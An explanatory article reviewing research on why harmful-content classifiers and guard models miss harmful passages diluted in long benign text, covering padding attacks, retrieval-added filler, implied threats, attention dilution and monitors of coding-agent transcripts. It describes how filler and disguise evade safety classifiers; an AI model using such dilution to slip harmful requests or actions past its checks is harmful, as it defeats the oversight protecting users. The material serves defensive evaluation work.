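# Testing harmful-content classifiers on weak, disguised or diluted material

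## What does it mean for harmful content to be weak or diluted?

A harmful-content classifier labels text, such as a post, prompt or document, as harmful or not. Social media platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to screen the prompts people send to a language model and the model's replies. Developers mostly test classifiers on short items that are plainly harmful. In a lot of real material, the harm is harder to detect because it may be confined to a few lines of a long document, fairly mild, or left for the reader to infer. Most of the systematic tests on long documents date from 2025 and 2026, and they show that a classifier that detects a threat presented alone often misses the same threat inside a long, otherwise innocent text.

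### One threat, weakened in different ways

Suppose a 2,000-word forum thread about a local football club contains a 40-word reply in which a man tells another member that he knows her address and will come round on Friday to break her arms. Those 40 words are the harmful passage, the part a moderator would judge harmful on its own. The other 1,960 words are filler. The harmful share of the thread is 40 divided by 2,000, or 2%.

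If the conversation around the same reply grows to 20,000 words, the thread becomes a sparse case. The harmful share of the text drops to 0.2%, but a moderator who found the threat would still take the same action.

If the thread stays at 2,000 words but the man instead threatens to let down her car tyres, the reply's intensity, meaning how severe the harm is, drops. The reply is still an open threat and still 2% of the text.

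In a third version he writes that her husband works late on Fridays, that her back door has never locked properly, and that accidents happen. No word in the reply would appear on a list of violent terms. This version is less explicit because the reader must work out the threat, but it is hardly less intense, and plenty of readers would find it more frightening. Disguising content also makes it less explicit, for example by using code words or putting a dangerous request in a story.

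It matters which of these a test varies, because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, chunking (splitting a long item into pieces and classifying each separately) raises the harmful share of the piece that contains the threat, but it doesn't make an implied threat any more explicit.

Sparseness can refer to the share of harmful text or to the amount of it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built test prompts by randomly mixing harmful and harmless sentences, so that they could set the length, harmful share, position and explicitness independently. Their sentences average about 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At a harmful share of 5%, a 600-token prompt therefore has room for about one harmful sentence and a 6,000-token prompt for about ten, so the longer prompt gives about ten chances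 to detect harmful text. For this reason they also ran a separate test in which they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added only harmless ones.

Intensity and explicitness are harder to separate, and published definitions often conflate them. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making language models less toxic, gives expletives and violence as examples of explicit toxicity, and stereotyping and microaggressions as examples of implicit toxicity. Most people would say these groups differ in severity as well as explicitness, so if a classifier does worse on the implicit group, either difference could be the reason. The Latent Hatred dataset could partly solve this problem. As *When to Invoke* (2026) describes it, the dataset contains 22,056 tweets, of which 6,346 are implicitly hateful, and each implicit example comes with a written statement of what it implies. A researcher could in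 principle compare each implicit tweet with its plain statement, which would keep the meaning roughly constant.

### Harmful share is not prevalence

"Low concentration" can also be used in a different sense, to describe how rare harmful items are in all the traffic on a platform. Facebook (2019) calls this prevalence, describes it as the "concentration of violating materials", and compares it to measuring pollutants in the air. Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses a sample of views to estimate the share of all views that showed violating content. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. YouTube has a similar measure, the violative view rate, which is the estimated percentage of video views that go to videos that break its rules, according to Google's *Transparency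 Report*.

These figures don't measure how much of each item is harmful. Meta assigns a view to the whole post, and its reviewers check the entire post for violations. A 2,000-word post with a 40-word threat therefore adds as much to prevalence as a post containing only the threat.

Prevalence and harmful share can both be small at once. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts of 2,000 words, each with one view, and 20 of them contain the 40-word threat. The prevalence is 0.2%, the harmful share of each bad post is 2%, and threats make up 0.004% of all the words on the platform. Adding filler to the 20 bad posts lowers only the harmful share, while adding innocent posts lowers only the prevalence.

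Ghorbanpour and Fraser use "prevalence" to mean the harmful share, the fraction of a single prompt that is harmful. The distinction between harmful share and prevalence across items matters in practice because a classifier that takes one item at a time gives the same verdict on a thread however many other threads exist. Prevalence across items affects how many of the classifier's alarms are correct.

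### From a score to a verdict

Most classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and then compare it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the classifier flags the item. Suppose a platform tries a classifier on 1,000 threads that people have already labelled:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful threads | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign threads | 45 | 855 | 900 |

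Recall is the fraction of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the fraction of benign items it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, because every item above the old threshold is also above the new one.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a model that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. On items of about 250 words, the 8-billion-parameter version had a recall of 88% and a false alarm rate of 15% under the strict reading, which treats "controversial" as unsafe. Changing only the cut-off, so that "controversial" counted as safe (the loose reading), lowered the same model's recall to 57% and its false alarm rate to 4%.

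A classifier's recall means little without its false alarm rate. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the language model LLaMA-3 on single sentences, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. It caught 98% of the toxic comments, but their precision figures imply that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. A detection limit is the smallest amount of harmful material that a classifier flags with a stated recall at a stated false alarm rate, so it also means little if the false alarm rate is left out.

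The choice of threshold depends on how serious the person choosing it thinks each kind of error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose one for a Google DeepMind system that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. They picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on innocent security questions that resemble attacks. Real attacks are very rare, so the team was willing to miss some to avoid false alarms on ordinary users.

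### Kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier is a keyword list, which flags any item that contains a listed word or phrase. It would miss the third version of the forum threat, which contains none. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that offensive language often relies on implied stereotypes, without slurs.

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard series. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that receives the item with a written instruction to classify it. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, the prompted model returns a verdict directly, so there is no threshold to adjust.

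A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model instead of its text. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token on the way to its output. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) writes the probe's output as σ(f(A)). A is the table of activations, with one row per token. The learned function f reduces the table to a single number, and σ maps that number to the range from 0 to 1. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. The designer has to decide how f combines thousands of rows into one number, and that decision matters a lot on long inputs. The simplest choice is to take an average.

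### Tokens, attention and logits

Later explanations of why filler weakens detection rely on a few facts about how language models work inside.

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens and updates each token's activations layer by layer. In the attention step, a token draws in information from other tokens, which in most current models are the ones before it. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives those tokens its own set of weights. The weights in each set add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more.

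The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A typical guard model gives its verdict as the next token, for example "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues define the logit margin as the logit of the unsafe verdict minus the logit of the safe verdict. A positive margin means that the model flags the item. If those two words are the only candidates, the probability of "unsafe" is 88% at a margin of 2, 50% at 0, and 27% at −1.

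The model computes these logits at the last token of the input, which Chen and colleagues call the decision token. The attention mass on the harmful passage is the sum of the attention weights from the decision token to that passage. If the decision token spread its attention evenly over the forum thread, about 2% would go to the threat. Trained models do not spread attention evenly, so the 2% figure is only a baseline for judging how well a model picks out the harmful passage.

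### Where weak cases come from

Long threads and documents are the obvious source of diluted harmful content, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point to forum moderation, conversations among many users, and screening text collections before developers train a language model on them. A filter that judges whole web pages has to handle a page with thirty harmless paragraphs and one harmful one.

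Retrieved documents can also dilute harmful content. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents related to a user's question and puts them into the prompt. One of the documents may contain a harmful passage, or a harmful question may be surrounded by harmless documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second case by adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and comparing the verdicts of five classifiers with and without the passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes went from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged a model's answer instead of the question, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers labelled a sample of 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. The remaining changes corrected mistakes, so the net damage is smaller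 than these rates of change suggest.

Model outputs have also become longer. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, and any of those steps may contain harmful content.

Some people deliberately add filler to harmful requests. To imitate them, Kramár and colleagues placed requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between whole code repositories. The matching benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token harmful request would make up less than 0.01% of a prompt that long.

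Some cases do not fit the idea of a harmful share. The long-document test for *AprielGuard* (2025), a guard model, covers harmful content scattered through benign text, but the model is also meant to recognise deceptive intent that emerges gradually over a long input. If no single passage would be harmful on its own, the harmful share cannot be calculated by dividing the length of the harmful passages by the total length.

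### Why short, clear tests do not settle the matter

Chen and colleagues observe that developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short text. In the 17 safety benchmarks they drew on, the average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words. The harmful request usually makes up most of a prompt this short. A score on such a benchmark therefore measures performance on text that is mostly harmful, and it may not hold for text that is only 2% harmful.

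Explicitness affects detection even when length is not a factor. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the model Qwen-2.5 on single sentences from OffensEval, a dataset of offensive tweets, and found a recall of 87% for explicit offence and 59% for implicit offence. The false alarm rate, calculated from their other figures, was about 31% in both conditions, so the gap comes from the model recognising fewer of the implicit sentences, not from it being more cautious in one condition. An average over both types would hide this gap and would depend on how many sentences of each type the dataset included.

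Results on short text also do not always predict which classifier will do better on long text. Kramár and colleagues report similar miss rates for four classifiers on short attacks (under 10,000 tokens). Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9%, a probe with learned attention weights 10%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 11%, and a probe that averages over all tokens 14%. On long attacks, Flash missed 6%, Flash Lite 55%, the attention probe 88% and the averaging probe 99%. The researchers had set the probes' thresholds on short text only. At its threshold, the averaging probe flagged 0.9% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the long benign prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. Flash's slightly lower miss rate on long attacks is not evidence that length helps, because the long attacks came from a different set of requests.

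## How much detection is lost when harmful text is a small share of the input?

Kramár and colleagues compared long and short attacks but couldn't isolate the effect of the extra text, which requires controlling the harmful passage, the filler and the proportion between them. Two other experiments controlled all three. In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues placed one harmful passage in a long text and asked guard models to classify the whole text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser scattered many harmful sentences among benign ones and asked general-purpose language models to list the harmful ones. In both experiments, recall fell as the harmful share fell, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the model and on what counted as a detection.

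### One passage in Wikipedia text

Chen and colleagues took about 15,200 passages, a mix of prompts and model responses labelled harmful or benign, from 17 safety benchmarks. They placed each passage in a longer text, assigning it one of five positions, from the very start to the very end, and one of eight target lengths for the whole text, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They filled the remaining space with extracts from English Wikipedia that a set of guard models had judged safe. They made two versions of each text, one with random extracts and one with the extracts that a text-similarity model ranked closest to the passage. This gave 30,400 items, with 2,200 harmful and 1,600 benign at each length.

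A guard model reads the whole item and should give the verdict that the passage would deserve on its own. The team tested 13 guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They scored two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, under both the strict and the loose reading, which makes 15 configurations.

Average recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. The table shows average recall at the five lengths for which the team gives figures by model, and the share of the input that a 100-word harmful passage would make up at each length.

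| Length of item (words) | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Harmful share of a 100-word passage | 39% | 10% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These averages leave out the two loose readings. When those are included, recall falls from 73.1% to 23.0%. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as "more than 50%", meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the guard models lost two-thirds of the detections they made at 256 words.

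Much of the loss occurs well before the extreme lengths. At 4,096 words, the length of a long article or a moderately busy discussion thread, the average guard model already missed more than half of the harmful items.

### Dilution or length?

Adding filler lowers the harmful share and also makes the text longer, and either could cause the loss in detection. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the target length, so the text was just as long but all of it was harmful.

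Recall for the repeated passages in this control fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. Recall for the passages in filler was 9 percentage points lower at the shortest length and 42 lower at the longest, where it was 25.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the loss and length a smaller part. The comparison at 32,768 words supports them well, because the large difference in recall there is between texts of equal length.

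The control is weaker evidence of how much length alone reduces detection. A 50-word passage appears about five times in the 256-word version and about 655 times in the longest, so the amount of harmful text grows with length. If extra copies make detection easier, the 18-point drop understates the effect of length. The drop could also overstate that effect, because hundreds of identical paragraphs are an unusual input, and a guard model may miss the harmful text for reasons other than length.

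The team also sorted the filler items by how much of the text was harmful. Recall on prompts was 73.7% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For responses, recall was 83.5% and 33.6%. This breakdown doesn't separate share from length either, since a 50-word passage is less than 0.5% of a text only if the text is longer than 10,000 words.

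### Recall and false alarms fall together

The false alarm rate was also lower at 32,768 words than at 256 in 11 of the 15 guard model configurations. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy on benign items fell by 1.30 points on average, but their table shows a rise of 1.30 points, so the minus sign in the text appears to be a mistake.

She and colleagues saw the same shift when they added Wikipedia passages to benign questions. Most changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", which was correct for these questions, and the overall false alarm rate fell. Harmless text seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the item contains anything harmful.

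A classifier that flags fewer items of every kind will lose recall even if it still separates harmful items from benign ones as well as before. Qwen3Guard shows how large this effect can be, because its strict and loose readings act as two thresholds. Under the strict reading, the recall of the 8-billion-parameter version that writes out its verdict fell from 88% to 33%, while its false alarm rate fell from 15% to 5%. At 256 words, the loose reading had a false alarm rate close to 5% and a recall of 57%, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 57% to 33%.

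For this model, 23 of the 54 lost points reflect a poorer ability to tell harmful items from benign ones. The other 31 reflect a general shift towards "safe", and an operator could in principle recover some of them by lowering the threshold for long items. The same calculation isn't possible for most of the other guard models because the data include only one setting for each.

### Large differences between guard models

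The average conceals a very wide spread. The table gives six of the 15 configurations.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarm rate, 256 words | False alarm rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
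| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard look about equally good at 256 words, but by 4,096 words WildGuard has lost more than 70 points and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard about 2. ShieldGemma flagged none of the 3,800 items at 16,384 words and none at 32,768, so its perfect record on benign items at those lengths is not evidence that it can tell them from harmful ones.

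Model size doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest model in the set, but the next largest, the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard4, had a recall of 7% at the longest length, while the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had 50%. Writing out reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably keep recall high either. GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning both do this, and their recall at 32,768 words was 45% and 15%.

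Average recall falls with each increase in length in Chen and colleagues' table, and every model ends clearly below its starting point, so their main finding stands. They also say that recall falls at every step across all 15 configurations, but the table doesn't support this for three of the models. Recall for NemotronGuardV2 fell to 17% at 4,096 words, then rose to 22% and 25% at the two longer lengths. NemotronGuardV3 rose from 14% at 16,384 words to 17% at 32,768. LlamaGuard4 also rose between those two lengths, but only by seven items out of 2,200, which could easily be chance.

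A bigger complication is that some models often gave no verdict in the expected format. At 32,768 words, this happened in 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's. The team counted each such output as a miss if the item was harmful and as a false alarm if it was benign, which is why WildGuard's false alarm rate was 43%.

Unusable answers can't explain WildGuard's collapse. Even if all of them were on harmful items, 691 harmful items would still have a readable verdict, and WildGuard flagged two. Unusable answers affect NemotronGuardV3's result more. Its reported recall at this length is 17%, but its recall on the harmful items with a readable verdict is between 24% and 45%, depending on how many of the unusable answers were on harmful items. Whether a harmful item gets an unusable answer or a wrong one matters in practice, because an operator's software can detect a malformed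 answer and send the item to a second check, but it can't tell that a well-formed "safe" is wrong.

### Position and type of filler

Guard models detected harmful passages more often at the start or end of a text than in the middle. In 256-word prompts, average recall was 7 points higher at the very start and very end than at the three positions between them. In 16,384-word prompts, it was 31 points higher. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points between the same two lengths.

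Recall differed between harmful passages at the start of the text and those at the end. In responses, passages at the start had the highest recall at every length, while those at the end did about as badly as those in the middle. In prompts, recall for passages at the end was relatively high up to 16,384 words, where it was 55%, but fell to 31% at 32,768. A test that always puts the harmful passage first will therefore overstate how well a classifier detects harmful passages elsewhere in the text.

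Chen and colleagues found that recall was 2 to 4 points higher, depending on length, when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful passage than when it was random. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception. Using random Wikipedia extracts as filler may therefore slightly exaggerate the loss for a document that stays on one subject.

Wikipedia is also an unusual place to find a threat, so the team repeated the test with three other kinds of filler. They took 800 passages and placed each in real chatbot conversations, in source code and in Chinese Wikipedia text, then ran six of the guard models. Recall fell in all three:

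| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Source code | 84% | 66% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 51% | 39% |

With only about 50 harmful passages at each length, differences of a few points mean little, but falls of 33 to 41 points are too large to be due to chance. The conversation figures are probably the most relevant to moderation, and they are the worst of the three at every reported length.

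### Many harmful sentences in a numbered list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead gave models prompts that mixed harmful and harmless sentences, each numbered, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. The instructions defined the type of harm, gave a short example and told the model to leave out uncertain cases. The models were versions of LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

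Most prompts had between 600 and 6,000 tokens, but Qwen-2.5 and Mistral also received prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. The harmful share was 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The paper's abstract gives 1% as the lowest share, but the experiments start at 5%. For each combination of settings, the researchers built 128 prompts from different random draws and pooled the results.

In their dilution test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept between 10 and 100 harmful sentences in place and added benign ones, which raised the total from 20 to as many as 200. Setting only the harmful share would not have isolated the effect of dilution, because removing harmful sentences also lowers that share. They counted sentences instead of tokens because token counts also depend on wording and on how each model splits text.

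For LLaMA-3, recall and precision both fell as the number of benign sentences grew, and the other two models also declined gradually. Some of the fall in precision, the fraction of flagged sentences that are harmful, occurs simply because there are more benign sentences to flag by mistake. For example, a model that finds 8 of 10 harmful sentences and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones has a precision of about 94% in a list of 20 sentences and 46% in a list of 200. Recall doesn't depend on the number of benign sentences in this way, so its fall is better evidence that dilution weakens detection.

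In this test, diluting the prompt still makes it longer. In another test, the researchers kept the length fixed and changed the harmful share. Recall rose with the share at every length, so length alone can't explain the loss. The number of harmful sentences also rose with the share, but together with LongGuard's repetition control, the result is good evidence that the proportion itself matters.

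### Is a harmful share of 25% the easiest to detect?

Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that performance, measured by macro-F1, peaks when a quarter of the prompt is harmful and gets worse when harmful content is sparser or denser. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for harmful sentences with the F1 score for benign ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But recall and precision for harmful sentences both keep rising when the harmful share goes from 25% to 50%.

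The researchers suggest that models carry an expectation of how common harmful content usually is. A simpler explanation is possible, because macro-F1 changes with the harmful share even if the classifier doesn't. Take an imaginary classifier that always has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| Harmful share | Recall | Precision | F1, harmful | F1, benign | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
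| 5% | 60% | 24% | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 60% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

This classifier is equally good in every row, but its macro-F1 still peaks at 25%, so the reported peak is weak evidence that models work best at that share. The rise in recall is more informative because a fixed classifier wouldn't produce it.

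### Knowing how much without knowing which

In long prompts, the models listed about as many sentences as were harmful, but their recall was well below what they achieved on single sentences. They were thus better at estimating how much of a prompt was harmful than at identifying which sentences were. For example, if 20 of 200 sentences are harmful and a model lists 20, of which 12 are harmful, it gets the harmful share right (10%) but its recall is only 60%.

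The models behaved very differently when they classified sentences one at a time rather than in a long list. LLaMA-3 flagged 37% of the toxicity dataset when it saw each sentence alone, though only 11% of the comments are toxic. In a long list, it flagged far fewer benign sentences but also missed more harmful ones.

Part of the lost recall therefore comes from a more cautious cut-off, much as with Qwen3Guard. For hate speech and offensive language, LLaMA-3 had a slightly better macro-F1 on the long lists than on single sentences at harmful shares of 5% and 10%. Whether the long-list results are worse depends on how serious a miss is. A moderator who must find every threat would prefer the single-sentence results, but one who has to read every flagged comment might not.

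### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

The two experiments test harmful shares that hardly overlap. Ghorbanpour and Fraser go no lower than 5%, while much of the loss in LongGuard occurs below that. The experiments also count detections differently, so results from one can't be used to fill in the range missing from the other.

LongGuard counts one "unsafe" verdict on an item as a success, while the list task requires the model to find each harmful sentence. Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful sentences and a model has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. Its sentence recall is 50%, but it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to flag the prompt. A recall of 50% on single-passage items is much worse because the model misses half of the harmful items. Real detections aren't independent, so the gap between sentence recall and prompt detection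 is smaller in practice, but a platform that only needs to know whether a thread contains a threat shouldn't estimate its miss rate from sentence recall.

The results also differ on the position of the harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token prompt, with a harmful share of 25%. The models did best with the first third and worst with the last, except that Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. In LongGuard the middle was worst, at least for prompts. The tasks and lengths differ too much to say why. The start of a text was a favourable position for detection in both experiments, but neither is a reason to expect the same pattern in every model.

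### Frontier models and commercial services

Neither experiment included a frontier model or a commercial moderation service. No published test appears to vary the harmful share for either as LongGuard does, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for them.

The closest evidence for frontier models concerns dangerous actions rather than harmful text. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger found that models including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, when checking transcripts of AI coding agents, missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low miss rate on Kramár and colleagues' long attacks. That result covers only one model and one type of harm, but it shows that a steep loss of detection isn't inevitable.

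The evidence on commercial services comes from a competitor. The model card for *GA Guard Thinking*, a guard model, reports results on a benchmark of inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The developer's model has an F1 score of 0.893, against 0.560 for Google's Vertex and 0.046 for Microsoft's Azure. Amazon's AWS service flagged every benign input. If these figures are right, commercial services can fail on long inputs by flagging everything as well as by missing harmful content. But the developer also created the benchmark, and a single score for each service doesn't separate the effect of a small harmful share from the effect of length.

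## Why does added benign text weaken detection?

A classifier reduces thousands of tokens to one verdict, and in most designs every token affects the result. Added benign tokens therefore pull the verdict towards "safe" even though the harmful passage hasn't changed. The effect is clearest in a probe that scores each token and averages the scores.

### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a probe scores each harmful token +4 and each benign token −2, and flags an item if the average score is above 0. If s is the share of tokens that are harmful, the average is 4s − 2(1 − s), or 6s − 2, which is positive only when s is more than one third. The probe therefore flags a passage of 100 harmful tokens in a 250-token item but misses it once the item reaches 300 tokens. In a 10,000-token item the average is −1.94, close to the −2 of an item with no harmful text.

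Lowering the threshold to −1.9 would let the probe catch the same passage in any item shorter than 6,000 tokens, but it would also flag some benign items. A news report about a murder, for example, might average −1.8 without containing anything harmful. As items get longer, the passage affects the average less, but differences between topics don't shrink, so beyond some length no threshold separates harmful items from benign ones well.

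Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of learned weights to get a score, then averages the scores. It missed nearly all the long attacks.

Similar evidence comes from a different task, detecting made-up claims in a language model's answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares averaging the token scores with taking the highest one. It measures AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one. For the model Mistral-Nemo, averaging was 8.1 points worse than taking the highest score when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points worse when the limit was 1,024. The gap also widened for a 70-billion-parameter model, but not for an 8-billion-parameter one, whose answers grew the least. Averaging still improved on Mistral-Nemo's longer answers, but by less than taking the highest score did,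 perhaps because a long answer can contain several made-up claims.

### Dilution in the softmax

Guard models don't weight all tokens equally. In each attention head, the decision token has a raw score z for every token in the input, and the softmax formula turns these scores into weights:

a_j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Because the weights add up to 1, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose an item has n tokens, of which k are harmful, and each harmful token has a raw score higher than the filler's by a gap Δ. The attention mass on the harmful passage is then:

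A = k·exp(Δ) / [k·exp(Δ) + n − k]

With 50 harmful tokens and a gap of 3, the attention mass is about 69% in a 500-token item and about 3% in a 32,000-token item. The last column of the table gives the gap that would keep it at 69%.

| Tokens in the item | Harmful share | Attention mass at a gap of 3 | Gap needed for 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 69% | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 34% | 4.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.6% | 11% | 5.9 |
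| 32,000 | 0.16% | 3% | 7.3 |

At a gap of 3, a harmful token has about 20 times the weight of a filler token at every length. The head therefore distinguishes the passage from the filler equally well as the text gets longer, but the filler tokens become so numerous that together they take most of the weight.

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 1.4 each time the length quadruples. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and calls the effect score dilution. If at least m other tokens have raw scores no more than Δ below the target token's, the target's weight can't exceed 1 / [1 + m·exp(−Δ)]. When such tokens make up a constant fraction of the input, the target's weight tends to zero as the input grows. The proof concerns the worst case in a single attention layer, so it doesn't show how much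 performance a whole model will lose. Some designs try to make the gap grow with the input, for example by multiplying the raw scores by the logarithm of the input size, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes for document search.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect outside safety. They put one bug into a code repository, or one error into a log of bank transactions, and kept it fixed while adding code or transactions around it. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped on short inputs but made little difference on long ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that each new token relies on the same attention weights. If only 3% of a reasoning token's attention is on the error, the token can carry only a small part of the information about it. This could be why guard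 models that write out their reasoning don't reliably maintain recall on long items, although nobody appears to have tested this.

Training only on short prompts can weaken detection further. The attention probe in Kramár and colleagues' experiments combines token scores with the same softmax formula. After training on short prompts, it missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged almost none of the long benign prompts. When the training also included long prompts, the same design missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that softmax weighting makes this probe flag too many long inputs, but in their results the version trained only on short prompts flagged too few.

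Softmax therefore makes dilution likely but not inevitable. Training a guard model on short text doesn't require it to learn a gap of 7, because a gap of 3 is enough to give the right verdict on nearly every training example.

### Measurements inside six guard models

Chen and colleagues looked for dilution in six of their guard models. They divided the attention from the decision token into the shares going to the harmful passage, the filler, and fixed text such as the guard model's instructions and formatting, then averaged each share over all heads and layers.

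As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while attention on the filler rose. Attention on the fixed text fell only slightly in most models, so most of the attention the filler gained came from the passage.

The softmax example explains the direction of these changes, but it would suggest much larger falls. For a 50-token passage with a constant gap of 3, the same 128-fold increase in length would cut the attention mass by a factor of about 28. The example leaves out the fixed text and assumes the same gap for every head. In a real model, some heads probably have a much larger gap, and the gap may widen on longer inputs.

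The logit margin between "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and recall fell with it. The average margin was lower at 32,768 words than at 256 in all six models. In several of them, the margin for many harmful items had dropped below zero, where the verdict becomes "safe".

In the repeated-passage control, attention on harmful text rose with length and the margins did not generally fall. This supports dilution rather than length as the cause. But recall in that control still fell by 18 points across the larger set of guard models. Either the six models held up better than the rest, or something besides lost attention reduces recall on long text. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes, limits on input length and token positions beyond those seen in training.

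### What the correlations can show

Attention, margin and recall all fall as items get longer, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. To check for a closer link, Chen and colleagues averaged each measure for each of the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. They then calculated partial correlations by removing the part of each measure predicted by a linear fit on the logarithm of length and correlating what was left.

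| Pair of measures | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the passage and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention on the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The three measures remain correlated after controlling for length. Margin and recall are correlated almost by definition, because a guard model flags an item when its margin is positive. The partial correlation of 0.65 between attention and margin is more informative.

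Even that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The 48 units come from only six models, so they aren't independent, and the p-values (below 0.0001) overstate the certainty. Controlling for length also doesn't remove differences between models. A better-trained guard model could have both more attention on the passage and a higher margin at every length, without one causing the other. Calculating the correlation within each model would have avoided this problem.

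The differences between models fit the explanation only loosely. Chen and colleagues report attention at 32,768 words in each model's strongest heads, the 5% that most consistently favour the passage over the filler. PolyGuard has the most attention on the passage in these heads (15%) and the highest recall of the six models (50%). But NemotronGuardV2 has higher recall than LlamaGuard3 (25% versus 15%) despite having less attention on the passage (4% versus 9%).

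Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as "not strict causality", because partial correlation can't rule out variables they didn't measure. They call dilution only the "leading mechanism candidate".

### Changing what the model attends to

Interventions are better evidence of cause, and Chen and colleagues ran two on harmful items of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 words. In the first, they hid parts of the input from the guard models. Recall was 47.8% with the full text visible and 70.2% with only the harmful passage and the fixed text visible. It fell to 24.0% when an equal amount of random filler was visible instead of the harmful passage. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful passage remains.

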